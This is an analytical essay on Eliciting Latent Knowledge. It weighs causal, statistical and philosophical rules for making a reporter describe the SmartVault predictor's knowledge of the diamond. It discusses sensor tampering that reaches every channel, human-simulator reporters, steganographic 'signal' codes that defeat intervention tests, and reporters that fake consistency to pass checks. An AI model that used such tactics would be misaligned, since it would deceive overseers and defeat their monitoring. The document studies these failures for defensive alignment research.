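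If they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties, including the one on late variables, and reject a plan if any reporter described tampering. They think a reporter that fails outside training has most likely failed by simulating a human, so when reporters disagree, an alarming answer that no human would have given deserves more trust. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for differing from the others. If training doesn't do this, a penalty that produces a direct translator only for some predictors, or only on some subsets of variables, could still be useful, because only one reporter has to describe the theft.

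## Looking for the common cause of many witnesses

A ban on human variables does not exclude a copy of the labeller's judgment, computed from the footage. But the copy does not affect the weight sensor under the pedestal or the police report, whereas the diamond affects both, as well as the footage. Another restriction on the chain uses this difference by requiring the referent to be the point where several causal routes begin.

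Suppose trainers have several records of each situation, such as different labellers' answers and different instruments' readings. A candidate for the common cause qualifies if it contributes to every record and if, once its value is known, a mistake in one record gives no information about mistakes in the others. The second condition excludes causes that are too far upstream. For example, the owners' purchase of the diamond contributes to every record, but someone who knows only about the purchase can still learn from the weight reading what the footage is likely to show.

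### The doorbell and the eardrum

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske faced the question of where to stop when tracing a signal's causes. According to the summary in his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal's content is the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. But a signal usually depends on many conditions along its route. The Brains Blog's *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes his example of a doorbell. Someone presses a button, the bell rings and the hearer's eardrum vibrates. The hearer's experience carries information about all three events, yet we say that he hears the bell.

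Dretske excludes the button by imagining a short circuit that rings the bell when nobody is at the door. The experience then still carries information about the bell but none about the button. The same test would exclude the bell in favour of the eardrum, because the experience carries information about the bell only while the bell controls the eardrum. Dretske saw this problem and appealed to perceptual constancy. A door looks the same size, shape and colour as we walk towards it, although its image on the retina keeps changing. He argued that the experience represents the door and not the retina, because it stays the same across many retinal states.

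Dretske also argued that a man may believe that Elmer died because he read it, heard it or saw it happen, and that we can't tell which from the belief alone. But in a voltmeter, a voltage can move the pointer only through one fixed series of events, so the pointer's position carries information about every event in the series. Dretske concluded that this is why voltmeters have no beliefs. A SmartVault with one camera resembles the voltmeter, since all the information the labels carry about the diamond came through the footage.

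Dan Ryder, commenting on the blog post, objected that constancy rules out any particular retinal state but not the whole list of states that produce the experience. The presence of some state on that list is at least as reliable a cause of the experience as the door is, and more reliable when something fools the eye. Simply stipulating that concepts can't cover lists would also be wrong, because some do, as "jade" covers two minerals.

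The post's author quoted an argument from Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) that our list of signs for a thing grows as we learn, so only the thing stays constant. Ryder answered that concepts can change as we learn, and that the longest list would be constant too. Peter Schulte revived the appeal to constancy in 2018 with extra conditions. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* calls his condition for ruling out disjunctions ad hoc, and Balthazar argues from colour constancy in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that the problem remains.

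Donald Davidson looked for convergence between people instead of within one person. In what he called triangulation, a child and an adult both respond to a table, and each also responds to the other's reactions. The relevant cause is where the lines from the child and the adult to the table cross. This excludes their retinas, because each retina is on only one of the lines. Davidson thought that the two must also communicate before either can have the idea of being wrong. The approach is weak for the SmartVault because the lines from two labellers watching the same monitor cross at the monitor.

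### Estimating errors without an answer key

Doctors who record the same patient's history can disagree, and often nobody can check who was right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate in such cases. According to the documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, the same model works for diagnostic tests.

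The model gives each case a hidden true class and each observer a fixed probability of reporting each class, given the true class. It assumes that observers err independently within a class. The calculation can start with the majority vote as a guess at the true classes. It then measures each observer's errors against the guess, revises the guess by giving reliable observers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure.

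Now apply it to three labellers who watch the same footage E. The footage is wrong about the diamond 5% of the time, and each labeller independently misreads it 2% of the time. A labeller's answer is wrong about the diamond when exactly one of these errors occurs:

0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.068

The method does not find this 6.8% error rate. Two labellers agree when both read the footage correctly or both misread it, which happens in 96.1% of cases. If they made independent mistakes about the diamond at a rate of 6.8%, they would agree in only 87.3% of cases. The method has to match the observed agreement, so its hidden class is what the footage shows, and it estimates that each labeller is wrong 2% of the time.

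A little algebra shows why it needs three labellers. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and give a labeller with error rate e the reliability c = 1 − 2e. If two labellers err independently about the same hidden variable, the product of their answers averages c₁c₂. Call this average m₁₂. With two labellers we have one equation for two unknowns. With three labellers we have three equations, which give:

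c₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

Here each average is 0.9216, so c₁ is 0.96 and the error rate is 2%. The equation also allows c₁ = −0.96, which would mean that everyone is wrong 98% of the time. Only the assumption that people are usually right excludes this.

The majority of the three labellers misreads the footage in only 0.12% of cases, but it is wrong about the diamond in 5.1%. Using five labellers reduces the error rate about the diamond to about 5.01%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%. Each labeller is wrong about the diamond in 6.8% of cases. If their errors were independent, the majority of three would be wrong in only 1.3% of cases.

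### Why one extra sensor is not enough

Suppose we add the weight sensor, which is wrong 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the camera. The causal graph now forks at the diamond W, with one route through the footage to the labellers and another through the sensor. Reliabilities multiply along a route, so the average product of the sensor's reading and the footage is 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882.

We cannot identify the diamond as a separate variable from that number. A footage error of 5% and a sensor error of 1% would produce it, but so would perfect footage and a sensor that is wrong 5.9% of the time, or the reverse. Dawid and Skene's method, which allows only one hidden class, again treats the footage as the truth, so it rates the sensor, the most accurate instrument, as the least accurate. Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in simulations, where the method underestimated the error rates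 of observers who shared mistakes and overestimated those of independent observers.

The police report is another witness, and it is independently wrong 2% of the time. Because the sensor and the report both depend directly on the diamond, they agree in 97.0% of cases. They would agree in only 88.1% if the footage were their only common cause. The formula for three labellers now applies to the footage, the sensor and the report, and gives the footage a squared reliability of 0.882 × 0.864 / 0.9408 = 0.81. Its reliability is therefore 0.9, and its error rate is 5%.

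| Record | True error rate about the diamond | Estimate with the labellers and the weight sensor | Estimate with the police report as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | 5% | 0% (taken as the truth) | 5% |
| Each labeller | 6.8% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Weight sensor | 1% | 5.9% | 1% |
| Police report | 2% | – | 2% |

The last column assumes that the analyst has allowed for two hidden variables. The two instruments can then outweigh any number of labellers. If all three labellers say the diamond is there while the weight reading and the police report indicate a theft, there is a 99.6% probability that the diamond is gone. A thousand labellers who all said "yes" would hardly change that, because together they count as one witness who is wrong 5% of the time.

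Judea Pearl gave the general condition for recovering a hidden variable. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) states it for graphs in which only one path joins any two variables: the hidden variable must have at least three neighbours, which may themselves be hidden. With the labellers alone, the diamond has one neighbour, the footage. Adding the weight sensor gives it two, and adding the police report gives it three. *Incomplete graphical model inference via latent tree aggregation* (2017) calls it "hopeless" to recover hidden variables at the ends of such a graph, which is where the diamond is when there are no sensors.

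Choi and colleagues state two further requirements that matter for a predictor. The first is that neighbouring variables must not match perfectly, as they do when labels are error-free. If the footage was never wrong in training, the footage and the diamond have the same value in every case, and no number of sensors can show that they are two variables.

The hidden variables must also have no more possible values than the records do. Otherwise, a single hidden variable with 2^m possible values could account for any pattern among m yes-or-no records by listing what each one shows. For five records, 32 values would be enough, and the variable would be a statistical version of Ryder's list. A predictor's variables are not limited to two values, so its designers would have to set a limit for the rule to work.

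### Panels of language models

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and they combine several judges in the hope that separate models make separate mistakes. Research on such panels measures how far this is true. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five openly available models with two prompts each, on pairs of answers for which they had trusted verdicts. They summarise a panel by an effective number of judges:

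n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the ten judges ρ was 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three more capable models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4. In the SmartVault example, the labellers' errors about the diamond have a correlation of 0.69, so the three labellers count as 1.26 independent witnesses. Any number of labellers with the same correlation would count as fewer than 1.45.

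Hossain and colleagues do not know why the stronger models share so many errors. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because strong and weak models tended to fail on different items. This gives some support for seeking different kinds of witnesses. But the majority vote of the three strongest models was still the most accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

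*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families gave about 2.2 effective votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same average quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors. Kohli took the majority of 100 human annotators as the truth, which is reasonable for questions about language, but in the SmartVault the same standard would count a mistake shared by most people as correct.

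Some newer methods model shared errors explicitly. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as the joint effect of an answer's true quality and of confounders, such as a liking for long answers, that influence several judges at once. It infers from the scores which judges depend on each other. One version then needs three groups of judges that are independent of each other, the same number as in Pearl's result. Across 12 public benchmarks, *CARE* reduced errors by up to 26.8%. *JABER* (2026) describes a method that considers two explanations for agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates the probability of each as more judgments come in.

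The scores alone are not enough to tell which hidden factor is the quality and which is a confounder. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the factor with the strongest influence across the judges. Where that seems unsafe, they suggest using a small set of items rated by people to identify the quality. Neither method is safe in the SmartVault. With enough labellers, the footage has the strongest shared influence on the labels, so the default would select it, and people who rate cases by watching the footage would confirm that choice.

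### More sensors

The obvious response is to install more instruments and protect them better. Going with the majority of the footage, the weight reading and the police report would give the wrong answer in about 0.17% of cases, compared with 5.1% for the labellers' vote. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them.

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a plan in which human labelers see readings from some sensors that the predictor is not trained to forecast. The Center replies that the reporter could learn to predict every sensor and then answer as a person who saw all the readings would. This need not take much more computation than the original human simulator. The reporter also need not know exactly which sensors exist, since it can forecast what a possible sensor would show and include the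 result.

The improved simulator is wrong only where most of the routes fail together. Such failures are rare in the example because the errors are accidental and unrelated. But the vault's search procedure selects plans by how good their predicted readings look, so it may find the cases where all the routes fail at once.

Another plan is to ask a model about sensors that nobody has built. Trainers would install randomly chosen sensors, train the model to predict each sensor's reading from its description, and then give it descriptions of imaginary sensors. Every sensor described in training was real, so a model that can tell that a sensor does not exist might predict what a dataset would contain if someone had entered a false description. And if the vault's AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds, the correct prediction for an imaginary sensor may be the tampered reading.

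People could also test the room afterwards, perhaps by building an X-ray machine that an AI designed. The Center gives several reasons this might fail. Tampering may already have affected the instruments that record the result. The experiment may also involve tampering, which would make a room look suspicious even if nothing had been tampered with before the test.

Trainers might therefore treat a room as suspicious only if a short series of actions exposes a problem. Suppose an AI that tampers for 10N + 100 steps leaves a situation that takes N steps to expose. After 200 steps of tampering, people need 10 steps to expose it, but after 1,100 they need 100. The Center estimates that tampering from scratch would take fewer than 100 steps, so under this test the most heavily tampered room would look the safest.

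Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that repeatedly improving and hardening the measurements could also produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

### More reporters and better evaluators

Trainers could also treat the reporters themselves as witnesses, training many on different data or from different random starting points and keeping those that agree with the rest. When contestants suggested this, the Alignment Research Center replied that it helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training favours certain human simulators, they will be the ones that agree. All the reporters learn from labels based on the same footage, so they are in the same position as labellers watching one monitor. This is why Christiano and colleagues' emergency plan rejects a proposed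 action if even one reporter describes tampering, instead of following the majority.

Some contestants proposed hiding random parts of the input from the reporter. This resembles Dretske's constancy, because the right answer stays the same while the evidence for it changes. A human simulator would have to work out whether the missing part contained a clue that a person would have noticed. The Center expects the simulator to assume that a person was confident enough to label the case, and to choose the best answer it can under uncertainty. This takes extra work, but so does translating from a predictor with the same gaps.

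Evaluators of increasing quality, H(1), H(2) and so on, look more promising because the proposal assumes that their judgments eventually become correct, but they are not independent witnesses. Suppose there are 100 kinds of tampering and H(n) detects the first 10n. Anything that fools H(5) also fools the four evaluators before it, so their agreement with H(5) adds no evidence about the diamond. As the Center warned, a reporter trained on these five might learn to answer as a better evaluator would, such as H(8), instead of reporting the truth, and it would then still miss 20 kinds of tampering.

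### Tampering that reaches every channel

*Is ELK enough?* describes a plan, which it calls "going into the matrix", in which the vault's AI tampers with all the sensors and feeds them the data they would have recorded if it had done nothing. One program, with output F, then controls what the camera and the weight sensor receive and what the police hear, so the causal routes that used to start at the diamond now start at F.

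Statistically, this is the same as the case of the three labellers, but one step earlier in the causal chain. F accounts for all the agreement among the records, and the diamond again has only one neighbour. More sensors do not help if the program feeds them too. One sensor that the program cannot affect would give the diamond only two neighbours, which is too few, so trainers would need two such sensors with unrelated errors.

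A rule that learned to track the diamond before the attack could still give the right answer during it. Trainers would infer the hidden variable's values from ordinary records, then look for a variable in the predictor that matches them. The diamond's presence would match, and the labeller's belief would not, because it does not cause the weight reading. But "a diamond, or something that affects every instrument as a diamond would" also matches, since it too causes every record and leaves their remaining errors just as unrelated. If no training case contained such a substitute, the two variables have the same value in every case, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them.

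Trainers could stage cases in which every ordinary channel fails together, and benchmarks for measurement tampering test language models on data of this kind. To label a staged case correctly, the trainers need a way to check where the diamond is that the staged tampering doesn't affect. All their labels would still fit "a diamond, or something that affects every instrument and that check as a diamond would".

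## Changing one variable and watching the answers

Trainers can't tell two variables apart using records in which both always had the same value, but they can run an experiment that changes one and leaves the other alone. A predictor is a program, so unlike with a real vault, they can experiment on it freely. They can set one of its variables by hand, recompute whatever depends on it, and see how the reporter's answers change. They can also compare the reporter's answers about scenes that differ in only one respect.

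### Flipping the fact and flipping the belief

The simplest rule of this kind makes a phrase refer to the variable whose change most reliably changes the answer. Suppose the labeller's belief matches the fact 95% of the time and her answer matches her belief 99% of the time. She says "yes" with probability 0.941 if we put the diamond in the room and 0.059 if we take it out, so flipping the fact W shifts the probability of "yes" by 0.882. Flipping her belief B by hypnosis raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.99, a shift of 0.98.

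Other figures would give the same ranking. For yes-or-no variables, the shift along a chain is the product of the shifts at its links, here 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882. No link can shift by more than 1, so adding a link never increases the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes a similar point about Rupert's theory, on which a term refers to its most efficient cause. Whenever a dog causes the thought of a dog, some sensory pattern causes it too, so the dog can't be the more efficient cause.

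Careful labelling narrows the difference. If the labeller's belief were right 99.9% of the time, the two shifts would be 0.978 and 0.98, and if it were always right they would be equal. An experimenter can still break that tie by freezing the camera's picture. Moving the diamond then no longer affects the answer, while hypnosis works as well as before, so the result favours the belief. Cohen's agent got a result of this kind by holding a piece of paper in front of its camera.

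### Mistakes that depend on correct uses

Jerry Fodor compared causal connections by asking which depend on which, rather than how strong they are. A horse on a dark night can make someone think "cow", but the thought doesn't mean "cow or horse on a dark night". Fodor's explanation in *A Theory of Content* (1990) is that horses cause the thought only because cows do. If cows couldn't make people think "cow", horses mistaken for cows couldn't either, but cows still could if nobody ever made that mistake. He called this asymmetric dependence. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, quotes his three conditions for a mental symbol to mean "cow". It must be a law that cows cause the symbol, cows must actually have caused some instances of it, and anything else that causes it must depend asymmetrically on cows.

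The dependence must hold now, whatever its history. Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell only because food first made it salivate, but its salivation is not a thought about food. A labeller who learned the word "diamond" from glass copies could still mean diamonds by it.

Fodor's theory is about symbols in the mind, but we can try applying it to the labeller's "yes". The table lists various changes and what can still produce that answer after each one.

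| Change | Can a fake still produce "yes"? | Can the diamond? | Can the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn to recognise fakes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone covers the camera | No | No | Yes |
| The "yes" button breaks | No | No | No |

The effect of fakes on the answer depends on the effect of diamonds, because people can stop being fooled by fakes and still recognise diamonds. Fodor's test therefore rules out "a diamond or a fake" as the meaning, so an owner who says the diamond is there after mistaking a fake for it has said something false. The purely predictive rule could not give this result. But the diamond's effect depends on the belief's effect in the same way. Covering the camera stops the diamond from affecting the answer while the belief still affects it, but anything that stops the belief from affecting the answer also stops the diamond from doing so. By Fodor's test, "the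 diamond is in the room" then means that the labeller thinks the diamond is in the room.

Fodor discussed a version of this objection. If dogs could affect a thought only through one visual pattern, then changing how dogs look would disconnect them from the thought but leave the pattern's effect intact, and the thought would mean the pattern. Real dogs affect us through many sights and sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this replaces one problem with another. Disabling one pattern doesn't disconnect dogs, and changing how dogs look and sound doesn't disable any pattern, so no connection is more basic than the others and the theory assigns no meaning. *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) challenges both of Fodor's reasons for thinking that, on his theory, thoughts don't mean nearby causes such as visual patterns.

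Extra instruments in the SmartVault would likewise prevent the footage from being the basic cause of the answer. The belief could still be the basic cause, because every route to the answer passes through it. We could rule out the belief by applying the test to it instead of to the answer, since a belief is not one of its own causes. But the referent would then be the footage if there were a single camera, and there would be no referent if there were several instruments. Trainers would also have to find the belief in the predictor first.

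A fake that passes every inspection violates Fodor's condition in a different way. When chemists could not tell jadeite from nephrite, both were thought to be jade, so anything that stopped one from prompting the thought "jade" would also have stopped the other. Each stone's ability to prompt the thought depended on the other's, but the condition allows only one-way dependence. Causes unconnected with the referent also violate the condition. An electrode or a tumour might trigger the thought "cow" even if cows could not, and a jammed button would produce a "yes" even if diamonds could not. Uslu reports these difficulties but thinks Fodor's theory may overcome them.

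Critics also ask why foxes causing the thought should depend on dogs causing it. We can't answer that the thought means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, because this presupposes the meaning that the theory is supposed to explain. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor can't consider only hypothetical cases that satisfy his conditions, and that we must ask whether the laws show this dependence in actual cases. To test this in a reporter, trainers would have to break the connection between the diamond and the answers inside the predictor, which requires knowing which variables represent the diamond.

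### Letting the reporter define the change

The researcher Abram Demski proposed using the reporter's own answers to find those variables. His entry won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest. It works as follows:

1. A person questions the reporter about a scene.
2. The person, or a random procedure, chooses a "what if": what if the answer to one question had been different?
3. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
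4. The predictor recomputes everything downstream of the change.
5. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and the person judges whether its answers are plausible.

This could expose a human simulator in the case of the vault whose footage is wrong 5% of the time and whose weight sensor is wrong 1% of the time. Both show the diamond in place, and the person asks what would have happened if the diamond had been gone. For a direct translator, the smallest change is to the diamond's location. The predictor recomputes the footage and the weight reading, and both now show the diamond missing.

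A simulator that sees both records has no access to the diamond's location, so the change can affect its answer only through the records. Altering the weight reading alone is enough to change the answer. Starting from even odds, someone who sees a diamond on camera and a low weight reading should put the probability that the diamond is gone at 84%. But the footage doesn't depend on the weight reading, so it still shows the diamond, and the person who asked about a missing diamond gets a scene in which one instrument looks faulty.

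The person could also ask for a scene in which the diamond is gone but all the records are unchanged. A translator can satisfy this request, for example with a state in which a program feeds the instruments false readings. A simulator can't, because it always gives the same answer to the same records. A trusted operator who staged tricks to improve the labels had to be able to carry them out. Here the person only has to specify the fact, so they could know the right answer in scenes too complicated for any human to stage.

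The changes therefore have to be genuine, and the Alignment Research Center doubts that trainers can ensure this. Making such a change correctly is much easier if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, but a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of claims has no fixed place for the diamond. The Center considered several definitions of an intervention for reporters that don't read fixed locations, and thinks none of them work.

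Its main counterexample is a reporter that simulates a human and monitors one part of the predictor's computation, which the Center calls the "signal". If the signal looks normal, the reporter answers as a human would. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of a hypothetical, and answers as a human would after seeing the footage and being told that description. The smallest change that produces the requested answer is then a change to the signal, so the search selects it, and the reporter's later answers pass every consistency test.

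Such a code can be very short. If removing the diamond properly means changing 1,000 yes-or-no variables, a 20-variable signal can specify any of about a million "what ifs". Trainers could try to erase the signal with random noise, but the reporter could repeat each value. If each of the 20 values appears 11 times and the noise flips 5% of the copies, a majority vote recovers the whole signal in all but about one case in 8,600. The repeated signal uses 220 variables, still far fewer than 1,000.

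Christiano and colleagues think an older proposal, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, has a related weakness. The proposal translates between two models by matching states that behave alike. Suppose that tampering hides a theft by making the diamond look safe. The best match in the human's model is a state in which the diamond is safe, because that state reproduces what the human's model predicts. A state in which the diamond only looks safe on the sensors fits less well.

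### The same footage with different facts

Trainers can also compare scenes without altering the predictor's variables. The human simulator gives the same answer for any two scenes with identical footage, while the direct translator's answers differ if the diamond is in only one of them. Several contestants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the predictor's state.

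The Alignment Research Center answered that a simulator can vary its answers at random. The simulator works out which worlds a person would consider possible given the footage, then picks one using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. If people give a 5% chance to theft behind a certain kind of safe-looking footage, when the true rate is 1%, the randomising simulator will give different answers to about 9.5% of pairs of such scenes, and the translator to about 2%. The simulator would get the higher reward, even though its variation has nothing to do with the diamond.

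Other entries rewarded only useful variation. In the most common version, a second model guesses the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and the reporter gets a higher reward when the guesses are good. Randomised answers may be little help to a second model with limited computing power. But the reporter's wording can carry hidden information. For example, a choice among four ways of saying "yes" conveys two bits. Trainers can limit this by allowing only a few fixed answers and penalising contradictions.

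A reporter could still encode a message in its choice of which possible world to describe. For instance, it could make up events on the dark side of the Moon without contradicting anything people can check. Trainers could avoid irrelevant questions like that, but the footage doesn't settle whether suspected tampering happened, so the reporter can encode information in that answer too. The Center awarded prizes to proposals that only this strategy could defeat, because it is unclear whether a reporter could encode information this way without too much computation.

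### A screen that goes up between frames

Sam Marks's prizewinning proposal compares scenes that are nearly the same. A robber puts up a screen showing the diamond and steals the real one. The screen takes 1 second to go up in the first attempt and half as long in each later attempt. By the tenth it takes about a five-hundredth of a second, and we can suppose that this is the first time it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives almost identical answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator says the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth.

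Marks proposed penalising such jumps. Trainers would find pairs of scenes that give the predictor similar internal states, and penalise the reporter if its answers about the two scenes are far apart. They could use questions whose answers people expect to change gradually, such as where an object is.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the predictor's state only slightly but may reverse the facts. The translator's answers must then change sharply, so the penalty may favour the simulator. Trainers could require a smoother internal representation, perhaps one in which the scene evolves continuously over time, but it is unclear whether one always exists. Small changes in the world can also have large effects, as when a slight change in a ball's momentum puts it somewhere quite different a few seconds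 later. The Center has found no definition of continuity under which the translator is reliably smoother than the simulator.

### Correlations across many scenes

Christiano and colleagues' consistency penalty compares a reporter's answers across many scenes. Each answer might look reasonable alone, but together they might show that the reporter mentions tampering only when a person could have spotted it.

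In the earlier example, the memory-reading action corrupts the camera 49% of the time, though people expect 1%, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all scenes. The table compares the two reporters' answers with those of a simulator that has learned to hide the pattern.

| Reporter, after the action | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
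| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Simulator that fakes independence | 29% | 29% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Either event is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe, so the simulator almost never reports both. People can notice this without knowing what the action does. The correlation between the simulator's reports of the two events is negative when people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe, and it can be positive when they overestimate it. To find out which to expect, trainers would run the reporter on many scenes and record four things: whether the action occurred, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond was safe, and whether it looked safe. From the frequencies of the 16 combinations, they could tell which way people were wrong, and they would then penalise the correlation expected of a simulator.

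Two events might be negatively correlated in reality, for example if the vault can fight the thief or tamper with the camera but lacks the resources to do both. Christiano and colleagues say the simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the real one.

The hope was that faking consistent answers would take more computation than honest translation. The reporter doesn't know which other scenes the trainers will compare with the current one, just as a suspect questioned alone doesn't know what the other suspect has said. Similarly, in complexity theory, a verifier with little computing power can check many more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one.

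But a reporter can also learn to beat the test. It starts with the human simulator's answers and looks for a feature of the scene, such as the memory-reading action, that would correlate two of those answers. It then finds which way people are wrong about the footage after this action, and adjusts the two answers together to cancel the correlation without changing how often the diamond looks safe. The last row of the table shows one possible result. Tampering and safety are independent, and the diamond still looks safe about half the time, but the reporter calls it safe in 29% of scenes when the true figure is 1%.

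By adjusting further, the reporter could even appear more consistent than the direct translator, because it can create correlations opposite to the ones that trainers penalise. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether this rules out the approach. They suspect that some way to cheat always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks alone would determine the truth. Cheating may not take much computation either, since a model much smaller than the predictor might find people's errors.

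They were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. The translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor contains a matching structure, perhaps two neurons, one for each minute, joined by a large weight. The simulator's answers fit it largely because the simulator searches for a story a person would find consistent.

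Trainers could therefore look for a reporter together with an argument that its answers will be consistent, and prefer arguments that are simple or based on facts about the predictor. Christiano and colleagues said they couldn't yet define such a "reason". The crudest reason comes from running the whole computation on many scenes and seeing that the answers are consistent, but this cannot distinguish the translator from a simulator that has learned to pass the checks.

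## Counting only the cases where the causal chain is normal

So far the causal rule has counted every label as evidence of what a phrase refers to, even labels from scenes with bad light or a screen in front of the camera. But when a child learning the word "dog" points at a fox on a dark evening and says "dog", the parent treats it as a mistake, not as a clue to what the word covers. The causal rule can likewise count only the cases in which the chain W → E → B → A works as it should. "The diamond is in the room" then refers to whatever makes people say so when the camera is accurate, the light is good and the labeller is paying attention.

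### Fidelity conditions

Dennis Stampe proposed this kind of restriction in a 1977 paper, to which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the recent debate about causal theories of thought. A photograph of Judy is not a photograph of her identical twin Trudy, however alike they look, because Judy helped to cause it. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years, although a tree may add no ring in a very bad year. Stampe handled the bad years with what he called fidelity conditions, such as normal weather. The rings mean what they would indicate under those conditions, so the rings of a tree that missed one give the wrong age.

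This gives the right result about fakes. A screen in front of the camera is not a normal condition, so it doesn't affect what "diamond" means, and an owner whom it fools into using the word says something false.

But the restriction doesn't exclude the links between the diamond and the answer. Even in good light, the diamond causes a "yes" only through the labeller's belief. In the worked example, 500 of the 10,000 labels came from a labeller with a false belief. Without them, 9,500 labels remain in which her belief always matches the fact, and the only errors are 95 slips at the button. Encoding these labels takes about 768 bits under either the fact hypothesis or the belief hypothesis. Dropping the abnormal cases removes the belief hypothesis's advantage, but it also removes every case that could distinguish the two, so they can't be told apart, just as when the labels contain no mistakes.

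Jerry Fodor raised two more objections. The first is that if only dogs in good light count, the thought might mean "dog in good light" instead of "dog". In the vault, "the diamond is in the room and the camera works" fits the normal cases as well as "the diamond is in the room" does. A reporter with the first meaning would at least err towards alarm, since it would say "no" whenever someone had tampered with the camera. Fodor's second objection is that a meaning fixed under one set of conditions need not carry over to another. In poor light, both dogs and foxes cause the thought, so it might mean "dog or fox" there. This matters in practice for a reporter, because the owners need its answers in the cases that the restriction left out.

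### Who decides what is normal

Trainers also have to tell which cases are normal. They can list some conditions in advance, such as working lamps and a rested labeller, but a thief can interfere in a way that isn't on the list. A complete list would have to end with "and nothing else has gone wrong between the diamond and the belief". That amounts to saying the belief matches the fact, and trainers who could check this would already know where the diamond was.

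In practice they will drop only the mistakes they discover. If they find 400 of the 500 false beliefs in the worked example, the gap between the two hypotheses falls to about 0.062 bits per label, and the belief hypothesis overtakes the other after about 16,000 labels instead of 4,100. Like more careful labelling, the sorting delays the selection of the human simulator but doesn't prevent it.

Biology offers a sense of "normal" that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is damaged and can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most philosophers who explain thought by function take a part's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it for. Under Larry Wright's earlier, looser definition, a thing's function is any effect that explains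 why the thing is there. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current keeps him from letting go, the function of his grip would then be to let the current through him. In Karen Neander's version, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that helped ancestors reproduce, and so caused selection to favour the genes for it.

On Ruth Millikan's account, normal conditions are the ones that explain past success. In her example, when a beaver splashes its tail on the water, other beavers dive. The splash signals danger because diving saved beavers' lives when there was danger. This would be true even if most splashes were false alarms, so "normal" doesn't mean "usual". The account also defines normal conditions without referring to beliefs that match facts.

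Critics also consider this circular, because a trait's function depends on the history of traits of its type, but biologists often sort traits into types by function. Neander and Alex Rosenberg reply that one can trace a line of descent without knowing any functions, and divide it at the points where selection for a given effect starts and stops.

### Toads, potassium and the distant object

A history of selection does not by itself settle which link in the causal chain a mental state is about. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that makes certain cells in a toad's midbrain fire when a worm passes. But it also favoured that mechanism for responding to worm-shaped images on the retina, since that is how the toad detects worms. Neander tried to settle this in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), which Martinez's review calls the first book-length defence of the view that content depends on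 the functions of the systems that produce a representation. According to *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, she argues that the retinal image carries information about the worm, but the worm does not carry information about the image. On her account, the content is the candidate that the other carries information about, which here is the worm.

Applied to the vault, this rule selects the fact, because the labeller's belief carries information about the diamond and not the other way round. Mutual information can't supply this asymmetry, since it is the same in both directions. But the rule may select a cause even further back than the diamond. Peter Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. The redness carries information about the potassium, so by this rule the toad's cells would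 represent potassium, though Neander thinks that perception represents only surface properties. Similarly, suppose that in every training case the diamond stayed in the room exactly when the door held. Then "the diamond is in the room" would mean that the door held, and a reporter that had learned this would still say "yes" after a thief tunnelled through the floor and stole the diamond.

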